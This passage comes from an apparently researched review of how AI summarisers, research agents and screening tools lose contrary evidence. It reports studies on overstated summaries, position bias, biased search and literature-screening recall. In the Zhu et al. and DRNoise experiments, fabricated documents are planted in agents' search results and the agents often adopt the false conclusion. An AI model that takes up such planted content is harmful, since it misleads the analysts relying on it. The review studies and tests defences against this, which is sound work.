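| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o selectively left out limits. The two rates are close for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5. The gaps for DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are uncertain because the last column covers only 20 abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any Claude model and the original abstracts.

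This is closer to selective loss of disconfirming evidence than the results on filings are, because removing a limit always makes a claim broader. But some changes are slight. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" may barely affect what a doctor believes, and the coding does not measure how much evidence each change removed.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of generalising were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The experts were writing for other specialists, so the gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with press officers.

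When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled compared with a plain request. DeepSeek broadened 29 abstracts with the plain request and 67 with the accuracy prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, falling from 14 to 8. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this.

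Newer systems still overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the main conclusions of research reports from 1 to 5 by how far they went beyond the documents the reports cited. A score of 3 or more meant a material overstatement. On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

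Those reports depend on searching as well as summarising. To separate the two, Singha Roy and colleagues turned off web search and gave two models the full text of the documents that their earlier reports had cited. They also told the models to calibrate claims to the evidence. Material overstatements fell from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced overstatements nearly as much. Instructions can't make a model restore a qualification it hasn't read, and a model with the full text may still leave it out.

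The scoring counts overstated claims but not understated ones, so it can't establish that overstatement is more common. A model did the scoring, and in a sample, one of the human annotators agreed with 62% of its findings of material overstatement.

Human summaries also have an advantage in more general comparisons. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked human raters to compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The raters judged the human summaries more informative and more faithful, even though these were shorter relative to the source, but found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. Informativeness covers evidence on every side, so this result concerns the loss of information in general rather than of disconfirming evidence in particular.

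### Minority views

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that many systems for summarising multiple documents rely on how often a point recurs, which leads them to favour majority opinions and present a consensus that does not exist. They tested ways of preventing this on film reviews, where critics directly contradicted one another on some aspect of about 40% of the films.

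In Aghaebe and colleagues' method, a model first records each critic's opinion on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A mathematical procedure then combines these opinions by finding the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics as a group, and a language model puts the result into prose. For comparison, the researchers also had models combine the reviews while writing the summaries, without this procedure.

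A separate model scored how well each summary preserved disagreements, from 1 to 10. The smallest LLaMA model scored 1.18 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.42 with the merging procedure. GPT-5's score fell from 6.66 to 5.13 with the procedure. In a manual check of 50 films, the researchers saw strong majority bias in LLaMA's summaries, while GPT-5's explicitly distinguished majority from minority opinions.

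The LLaMA results suggest selective loss, since minority opinions were disproportionately missing. They don't measure it precisely, because Aghaebe and colleagues did not compare how often majority and minority opinions of equal importance were kept. They also did not test an ordinary request for a summary. The GPT-5 result indicates that losing minority views is not inevitable.

Merging opinions would not necessarily protect an analyst's most important evidence either. If seven critics praise a film's pacing and three criticise it, a summary written to disagree with as few critics as possible will call the pacing good. Under the same rule, nine weak reports in the border file would outweigh the blood delivery. Film critics can reasonably be counted equally, but items of evidence differ in diagnosticity.

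### Position in the text

The position of evidence in a source can also affect whether a summary includes it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary. The researchers scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech, with a score of 0 if the summary left the speaker out.

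Speakers in the middle tended to fare worst. The fitted curve for Claude Sonnet 4 starts at about 0.46 for the first speaker, drops to 0.16 two-thirds of the way through, and rises to only 0.22 at the end. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of the middle speakers entirely. The effect was smallest for GPT-5, which fell from about 0.50 to 0.40.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect. It shrank when Cunningham and colleagues had each model summarise every speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combine the results by theme. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the lowest point of the curve from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowered the first speaker's score from 0.46 to 0.38.

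Position bias in summaries is less of a concern if the important material comes first. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) tested this by shuffling the text of financial reports. Claude's summaries then stopped favoring certain positions, which suggests that it had been selecting passages for their importance rather than their position. The opening speakers in a parliamentary debate may also have more to contribute, so speaking order may explain only part of their advantage in summaries.

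A position effect causes general loss, because it removes whatever is in the middle of a file regardless of which hypothesis it supports. The loss becomes selective when contrary evidence tends to be there. An analyst could cause this unintentionally by putting the strongest supporting reports at the top of the file and leaving the contrary ones until later.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that, after they allowed for speaking order, the Claude summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. Phi-4's summaries showed the same pattern, but only once the step-by-step procedure had reduced the number of speakers they left out. This is selective by political group, but whether it suppresses disconfirming evidence depends on the question, since left-of-centre speakers may defend a proposal in one debate and oppose a different one in the next.

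### Omission as measurement error

Researchers increasingly use summaries as data, for example to count how many companies report a certain risk. William Grieser and three colleagues treat mistakes in such summaries as measurement error in a paper revised in July 2026. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they distinguish omission from injection, in which the model adds something. They had four models summarise the risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. An overall omission rate measures how much the models leave out, whereas selective omission would mean that the rate varies with what the omitted material says.

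Suppose 40% of companies in one industry report a supply risk and 20% in another do. If summaries omit the risk 30% of the time in both industries and never invent it, a researcher will count 28% and 14%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, but the first industry still looks riskier. *From Prompt to Variable* states the general rule that equal error rates across groups pull differences towards zero, as long as the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one.

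Now suppose the first industry is booming, and its summaries fill up with good news. They omit the risk 60% of the time, compared with 10% in the second industry. The researcher will find the risk in 16% of the first industry's summaries and 18% of the second's, and conclude that the second industry is riskier.

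## Experiments on search and triage

In most of the summary experiments, the model received the documents it had to summarise. An analyst's assistant usually has to find the documents first, and its summary can't include evidence it missed at that stage.

### How a research agent chooses what to read

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent as having three basic actions. It can query a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts. It can also fetch one of those pages and read it in full, or stop and write its report. The model picks each action based on everything it has read so far.

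Suppose an agent working on the border file first reads two articles about the exercise. Its next query will probably use their vocabulary and return more articles like them. It may open the pages whose extracts fit the story it already has and skip a notice about medical supplies. It may then stop searching because four sources agree.

A stopping rule can bias the evidence an agent collects even if it picks documents at random. Imagine a large collection in which half the documents support a claim (+1) and half oppose it (−1). The agent opens one document at random and stops if it supports the claim. Otherwise it opens one more and then stops. Half the time it ends with an average score of +1, a quarter of the time with 0, and a quarter of the time with −1. Over many runs these scores average +0.25, although the average for the whole collection is 0.

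Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 label the errors in agents' logs. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 tasks in one benchmark and 20 of 100 in another. MiroThinker, an open model, searched for longer, but it wrote ineffective queries on 47 of 100 tasks in the second benchmark. Among agents that write full reports, one ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on a single source in 10 of 100 reports, and another did so in 23. These steps fail often, but an agent that stops early or searches badly misses evidence on every side, so most of these counts could reflect a general loss of evidence rather than suppression of disconfirming evidence.

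### Estimating what the agent did not read

To detect bias in an agent's search, a researcher has to compare what the agent read with what it could have read. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes a pool of documents for each question in advance. Each document has a score from −1 to +1 for the direction of its evidence. The average score over the whole pool is the target, and the average over the documents the agent opened, called the Opened Mean, may differ from it.

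Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), estimates the pool average without seeing the scores of the documents that the agent left unopened. It borrows an idea from opinion polling. If a pollster is four times as likely to reach a retired person as a worker, each worker who does answer should count four times as much. In the same way, CESS gives more weight to a document that the agent was unlikely to open. It also predicts a score for every document in the pool before the search starts, and uses the opened documents to correct those predictions:

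estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(score − prediction) / (N × p × s)]

Here N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For each opened document, p is the probability that the agent would choose it in that round, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round.

Suppose a pool has five supporting documents that score +1 and five opposing documents that score −1, with every prediction set to zero. The agent opens one document, with a 16% chance of choosing each supporting document and a 4% chance of choosing each opposing one. It therefore opens a supporting document 80% of the time, and the Opened Mean averages +0.6. After the correction, a supporting document gives an estimate of 1/(10 × 0.16), or +0.625, and an opposing one gives −1/(10 × 0.04), or −2.5. Over many runs, the corrected estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 −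 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is the pool's true mean.

But a single run could return −2.5 on a scale that ends at −1. CESS therefore moves the corrected estimate partway back towards the average prediction and limits the result to the scale. This makes short searches more stable, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

The main test used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Two open models wrote the queries, and the researchers ranked the same documents in three ways: in their original order, with supporting evidence first, and with opposing evidence first. Switching between the last two orders moved the Opened Mean by 0.24 on average. With CESS, the shift was 0.15, and the average error fell only slightly, from 0.174 to 0.158.

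Xiao and colleagues then tried CESS on a public agent, Open Deep Research, with 36 debatable claims. They changed only the agent's search tool, replacing it with one that recorded the probability of choosing each document. They compared 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair started with the same query and random draws, but one ranked supporting documents first and the other ranked opposing documents first. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 64% of pairs and opened different sequences of documents in 75%. Since only the ranking differed, this is good evidence that what an agent reads early changes what it looks for later.

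After two documents, the ranking had shifted the agent's Opened Mean by 0.58. CESS cut this shift to 0.07 and reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 without using any document the agent opened. A separate test with up to ten rounds included a simpler method, which moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer to other questions. This method was more accurate than CESS but more sensitive to ranking.

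In 49% of the public agent's runs, the first two documents pointed in a different direction from the pool as a whole. Part of this error comes from reading so little, which can miss evidence on either side. In an evenly split pool, two documents drawn at random would agree with each other half the time and suggest a lean that the pool doesn't have.

An analyst would have trouble using CESS on the open web, where nobody knows the full pool of documents or the probability of opening each page. When some documents have no chance of selection, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. In one simulation, a fixed rule determined the agent's choices, and it could reach only 3.6% of documents on average. The resulting range covered about 96% of the scale, making it almost useless to an analyst.

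The target can also be misleading. On the debatable claims, scores show which side a document supports but not how strongly, and every document counts equally. The border file would therefore average +0.8 in favour of an exercise, because nine reports point to an exercise and one to an attack, even though the file as a whole favours an attack. Xiao and colleagues allow for weights, but whoever set them in advance would already have to know that the blood delivery mattered.

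### What the correction cannot attribute to the search policy

Xiao and colleagues prove that correcting the results of two search policies with CESS and then comparing them cannot show which policy was at fault. Both corrected results estimate the same pool average, so the expected difference between them is zero, however differently the two policies read.

Measuring the effect of a policy requires an experiment that varies the policy. The researchers ran 4,800 searches, varying whether the agent or a uniform random draw chose the documents and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search ran for ten rounds. They repeated each combination three times per question. The effect of letting the agent choose documents was moderately repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between repeats. The effect of letting it decide when to stop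 had a correlation of only 0.10, even though the agent stopped after about five rounds on average. A few runs therefore can't show much about the effect of early stopping on any one question.

Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of document choice (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models), which is consistent with the proof. A low corrected difference between two agents therefore does not show that they read equally balanced evidence.

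Even the direct experiment doesn't show whether an agent left to itself avoids disconfirming evidence. The researchers put one side first, and in the medical reviews, a positive score means that a treatment increased some outcome, not that the study agreed with what the agent already believed. The results do show that a one-sided ranking can lead to a one-sided reading list, and that what the agent reads affects its later queries.

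### Giving way to a single document

A single document that contradicts the rest of the evidence can dominate an agent's report, which would be unlikely if agents simply defended their first answer. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents to support it. One trial document, for example, forecast that trusts would become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry. The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models.

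No report endorsed the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with a single document. Adding more documents that repeated the claim made little difference, with the rate peaking at 61.0% for three documents and falling to 58.3% for five. The document's position in the search results also mattered little, since the rate was 66.2% when it was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Its appearance mattered more, as agents adopted the conclusion 61.0% of the time when documents looked like scientific papers and 37.5% of the time when they looked like social media posts.

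Timing had the largest effect. Adoption was 40.5% when the document was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false claim early has some chance of finding evidence against it.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document uploaded and 54% with three. Zhu and colleagues had to upload the documents as local files, which may have made them look like material the user trusted.

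The 0% starting point needs careful interpretation because some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, and an agent would be unlikely to invent the same ones by itself. The agent might also find no other source that mentions them, in which case it has accepted the only source on a topic, not overruled better evidence. *DRNoise* (2026) avoids this problem by ensuring that the agent can always find evidence for the right answer.

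Each of its 100 tasks has two separate chains of records that lead to the same answer, though no single record states it. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work this out from certificate dates and arrival logs, or from payment and gate records. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking trade article that names the wrong supplier.

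| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

On tasks they had solved before, the four models switched to the specific false answer between 73% and 98% of the time, so most of these errors were not random. A different agent program running GPT-5.4 did somewhat better but still fell from 70% to 22%.

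The logs for GPT-5.4 show part of the reason. The model made 7.1 searches per task without the false article and 4.5 with it, and the share of tasks on which it collected a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. It had found at least one true record every time. GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly when it received all the records along with the false article and didn't have to search. So most of the damage depends on the search, although in some runs the agent repeated the article's claim even after finding records that refuted it.

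### Why one system can fail in both ways

An agent that ignores contrary evidence and an agent that surrenders to it sound like opposites, but both may be stopping at the first thing that looks like an answer. *DRNoise* includes a simple model of this. Suppose an agent has read a false answer and needs m further pieces of evidence to refute it. Every search finds the next piece, and the agent reasons perfectly once it has them all. Before each search, however, there is a probability s that it stops and gives the false answer. The probability that it ends up wrong is then:

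1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20%, the agent is wrong 20% of the time when one record is enough and 67% of the time when it needs five. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before using it.

The formula doesn't depend on which side the agent started on. In the border file, a defence ministry statement that the troops are on exercise answers the question directly, but the agent has to piece together the case for an attack from a delivery record, the shelf life of blood and the location of the hospitals. An agent that settles for the statement will miss the disconfirming evidence. If the records instead point to an exercise and a fluent, false article announces an attack, the same habit may lead the agent to abandon a correct conclusion. The disconfirming evidence is then in the records it never collected.

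Both failures can occur in a single run. Early documents steer the queries, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, and a document that arrives late goes into the report before the agent can check it, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

This would make the loss depend on the form of the evidence, and only indirectly on which hypothesis it supports. Over a varied set of questions, the effect on leading hypotheses might cancel out, but in intelligence work it probably wouldn't. An army planning a surprise attack issues direct statements about exercises and hides its real preparations, so the contrary evidence tends to be scattered and indirect.

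This also means that obvious instructions can backfire. An agent told to distrust any source that disagrees with the others will be harder to fool, but it will also dismiss the blood delivery. An agent told to take contrary documents seriously may give more weight to the false article. It makes more sense to have the agent check summaries against the underlying records, whichever side they favour. In *DRNoise*, when the false article was present, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100, while an instruction that distinguished summaries from records raised it to 67. The researchers knew what the trap was when they wrote that second instruction, so the score would probably be lower in ordinary use.

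Zhu and colleagues had mixed results with more general defences. On DeerFlow, false conclusions appeared in 60–76% of reports without any defence. A prompt asking for verification reduced this to 37–57%. Adding a second agent to check the finished report lowered the rate further with two models, to 15% with one. With the third model, it raised the rate from 57% to 62%. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results and could find the misleading document again.

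### Recall in literature screening

Triage raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Researchers writing a systematic review may retrieve thousands of papers, then screen titles and abstracts to decide which to read in full. They judge a screening tool mainly by its recall, the share of relevant papers it keeps. Precision is the share of kept papers that are relevant.

High overall recall can hide the loss of the items an analyst most needs. Suppose a file has 200 relevant items, of which 190 are ordinary and 10 count against the leading explanation. A filter that keeps 186 of the ordinary items and 4 of the contrary ones has an overall recall of 95%, but its recall is 98% for ordinary items and 40% for contrary ones. Overall recall would still be 93% if the filter had dropped all ten contrary items, because there are so few of them.

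Reported recall varies widely. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested models on 34,528 papers from 24 reviews. Seven older models missed 47% of the relevant papers on average, and two newer ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, missed 51%. Recall depended more on the topic than on the model, with averages ranging from 15% on one review to 82% on another. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* found that small models could keep every relevant paper when the prompt favoured inclusion, but they also kept many irrelevant ones.

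In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) also reached perfect recall by combining the votes of several models. Only 27.5% of the papers this method kept were relevant, but it cut the human workload by about 90%. The perfect score came from a test set drawn from 2,000 papers, of which just 52 were relevant. When Zabaleta and Lin later checked 500 of the 36,816 papers that the models had rejected, they found two that belonged in the review. At that rate, the models would have rejected about 147 relevant papers, compared with 1,819 that the review kept, so recall would be about 93%. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a method with perfect recall on a small test set can still miss relevant papers.

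People also miss papers, sometimes as many as models do. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared a lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and seven model runs on 1,131 papers about the social meaning of gaze. The human workflows kept 82–83% of the papers that proved eligible. GPT-5.4 did equally well when given the papers in batches of about 100, but kept only 67% when given them all at once.

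Workflows with similar totals lost different papers. Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same instructions produced different decisions on 29 of the 316 eligible papers. Seven eligible papers were each kept in only one of the nine workflows, always by a human. People may be better at recognising unusual papers, but the lead reviewer found six of the seven and also made the final decisions on eligibility, so the comparison may favour that reviewer's reading of the criteria. The models kept six eligible papers that both human workflows had missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two models identified a study of time pressure in software teams that both human screeners had missed.

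Screening recall also excludes relevant papers that the search missed. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) estimates its screening recall at 98.6%, but only for papers its queries returned. If those queries found 70% of the relevant papers, for example, overall recall would be about 69%.

These studies break down their results by model, prompt, review topic or selection criterion. None appears to report recall separately for papers whose findings went against the majority. A review team could add this figure with fairly little extra work, since it has to record each included study's findings anyway.

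*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* raises the concern that a model may favour randomised trials over observational studies because it saw more of them in training, even when a review accepts both. If the rarer kind of study tends to report different results, such as harms that emerge only after years of use, this preference would bias the review's conclusion even if the model ignored the findings when screening. That remains a hypothesis. *SciLitBench* measures a later stage, in which models extract information from papers that have passed screening. The best models recovered 30% of the evaluation results that human annotators had recorded and 25% of the limitations. Both figures are poor, and the small gap between them suggests that the models mostly miss information of all kinds rather than limitations in particular.

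A few missing papers can affect a review's conclusions. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software-testing tools, checked 207 of the papers its filter had rejected and found one mistake, a rate of 0.48%. That implies about four missing studies in the whole review. One of its findings rested on a majority of 42 out of 83, which four contrary studies would turn into a minority. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a second check recovered three eligible studies that a first pass had rejected, and two of them were among the most consequential in the review. That first pass used a fixed set of rules rather than a language model, but missing studies affect a review the same way in either case.

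Adding a second model is only a partial safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two models and sent uncertain cases to a person. But if both models confidently reject a relevant paper, no person reviews it. Papers that are unusual in a way both models handle badly would be the most likely to be missed.

### Recall in security alerts

Companies run software that raises an alert whenever activity on their network matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so the leading explanation for each new alert is that it is harmless too, and signs of a real attack are the disconfirming evidence. Analysts either close each alert or escalate it for investigation.

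Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. Their sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Agents running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, could search the surrounding logs before deciding. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the agents' reasoning, and the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the method.

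The best version missed 91 attack alerts, while its scores imply only about one false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts. A merely careless assistant would have made both kinds of mistake.

Empty searches seem to have made the agents more likely to dismiss real attacks. One version of the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its log searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty search is evidence that an alert is harmless only if the search would probably have found something during an attack, and the agents had no step for checking that. The link may not be entirely causal, because the attacks that leave few traces are also the hardest to recognise.

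Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that treats the two decisions differently. To close an alert, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. One agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third either decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the earlier versions. This is encouraging, but the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it.

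Older systems that learn from analysts' past decisions also have low reported miss rates, according to *CORTEX* (2025). Such a system may learn the analysts' mistakes along with their skill, since a real attack they wrongly dismissed would be labeled harmless in its training data.

Unlike the literature-screening studies, the study by Tsegai and colleagues separates the attack alerts by type. Of the 225, 126 came from an attacker guessing the names of web directories and 94 from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. The best recall among the five original versions was 68% for the first type and 50% for the second. Three more alerts came from scans for running services, and two from the moment when the attacker gained administrator powers. The researchers rightly draw no conclusions from such small numbers. But AIDA missed seven attack alerts, so it could have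 missed all five of the rare ones, including both signs that the attacker had taken control, and its recall would still have been 96.9%.

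## Experiments on reasoning when the evidence is in view

An assistant can find the blood delivery in the border file, report it in full and still conclude that an exercise is very likely. To study this failure, researchers give a model the contrary evidence and check whether its conclusion changes.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of agents on tasks from eight areas of science, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. For a sample of runs, a language model labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or belief update, and marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result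 and carried on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and only 26% included a belief revised because something had refuted it.

The labelling model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models under study. Its labels were reliable in a check of 25 traces, where it agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time and the humans agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. The percentages are harder to interpret. Some of the unused results may have been routine, since the rate was highest (82%) on tasks where the agent mostly follows a procedure and lowest (60%) on tasks where it has to test hypotheses. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it. Ríos-García and colleagues also did not compare how agents treated supporting and contrary results, so their figures show that agents lose evidence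 during reasoning but can't establish whether they lose contrary evidence more often.

A model might not change its conclusion in response to contrary evidence for at least three reasons. It may be biased toward its first answer. It may rely on what it learned in training even when the data contradict it. Or it may fail to work out what each hypothesis predicts, and so cannot tell which one a result favours.

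### Agents that diagnose a faulty system

An experimenter has to know what the agent should have concluded from each result to separate these explanations. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms for this purpose in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*. Each has 20 genes connected in a network, three external signals and three measurable traits. All the names are invented, so a model can't draw on real biology. Each organism has one hidden fault, which is either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switches off.

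An agent can block or boost genes and activate signals, up to 31 times, and see how the traits respond. It must then name the fault before attempting a rescue, an intervention that returns the traits to their healthy range.

The study covered seven models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5. All of them were better at rescuing organisms than at diagnosing them. Opus 4.6 rescued all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but found the fault in only 55%. This is possible because changing a gene further down the network can compensate for a fault without correcting it.

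Gogleva and colleagues looked for the cause across 420 sessions on 60 organisms. They split each model's sessions by the number of experiments and found an accuracy of 0.26 in the half with more experiments and 0.29 in the other half, which suggests that the agents had not simply done too little work. The evidence was also available, since an agent could in principle have identified the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms.

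For 43 organisms, at least one other fault could explain the initial symptoms, and some available experiment could distinguish it from the true fault. Agents did not look hard for these discriminating experiments, which made up 24.1% of their choices, compared with 19.2% for random selection. But agents ran so many experiments that they came across discriminating evidence in 91% of sessions, usually with plenty of time left. Their accuracy in those sessions was 0.30.

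In one session, the agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce, but none was decisive by the study's threshold. The agent ran more experiments and still named G008. Once it could no longer change its answer, it ran a decisive experiment. A fault in G008 should have produced a reading of 0.79, but the reading was 0.60.

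The 91% somewhat overstates the evidence the agents had. An experiment counted as discriminating if it separated the true fault from one rival, and these organisms had 2.3 rivals on average, so some agents may have ruled out one rival but not another. But accuracy was just as poor, at 0.31, on the 14 organisms where only the true fault could explain the initial symptoms, though agents still had to work out what each possible fault would do to the network.

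### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

Gogleva and colleagues next cut off recorded sessions just before the diagnosis and gave the evidence to all seven models with varying amounts of help.

In the easiest version, the prompt gave the model two possible faults, the reading each one predicted, and the actual reading. On 69 decisive results, the models picked the right fault 97–100% of the time. In the next version, the prompt also told the model that one of the faults was its current hypothesis and asked whether to keep it. Every model dropped a refuted hypothesis at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek V3 had the weakest result, because it was too ready to give up a supported hypothesis and kept it only 74% of the time.

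The harder versions used whole session logs, which had a median of 22 experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 43 organisms.

| Model | Log, two faults and their predictions | Log and two faults | Log only | Model's own live session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
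| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

Models had little trouble finding the decisive result in a long log, as the first column shows. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% on a choice where guessing would get about half right. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that this is the step where the models fail. In the border file, the equivalent would be a model that doesn't work out for itself that an army about to attack would need blood, but reasons correctly once someone points out that blood deliveries are twenty times more likely before an attack.

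The conclusion is persuasive, but two details complicate it. Qwen 3.5 named the fault from the log alone 77% of the time, yet chose correctly between two faults only 53% of the time. A model that can name the fault unaided should be able to pick it from a list of two, so the form of the question must matter as well. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and were prompted to "reason briefly". Working out what two faults predict for 22 experiments takes a lot of space, so models with more room might have done better. The pattern did repeat with logs from Qwen's sessions, where supplying the predictions raised accuracy by a median of 35 percentage points.

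In live sessions, agents that had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had pushed it in only one direction. Testing both ways may make the evidence easier to interpret. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly, and the study can't be used to determine whether the suspicion or the testing came first.

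### Revising on uninformative results

The same probes included 43 results for which the two faults predicted almost identical readings. Such results have almost no diagnostic value, but models identified this only 30–53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was closer to the reading, even though the difference was smaller than the measurement noise. When one of the faults was their working hypothesis, the best model abandoned it because of noise in 5 of 43 cases and the worst, GPT-4o, in 13.

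Tests of clinical reasoning have found the same error. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* describes the script concordance test, which presents a patient and a proposed diagnosis, then adds a new finding. The test-taker rates on a five-point scale how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, with "no change" as one option. A panel of experts sets the scoring standard.

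Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions and gave them to ten models. According to the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The best models matched medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. They chose extreme ratings too often and failed to recognise findings that should have made no difference.

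Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning were especially prone to extreme ratings. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored above GPT-4o, so longer reasoning doesn't always lower scores. The scores measure agreement with a panel, and a model could disagree with the panel and be right.

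These models are now well out of date. A later evaluation by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both scored 78% on its overall measure of clinical reasoning. The models it tested were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete but weak at the start of a case, when there is little information. The overall measure combines several skills, so it doesn't show whether newer models still overreact to single findings.

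Overreaction is also a problem for analysts. A model that changes its conclusion in response to an uninformative report gives that report weight that should go to informative ones. This may partly explain why a single misleading document can overturn an agent's report.

### Keeping the first answer

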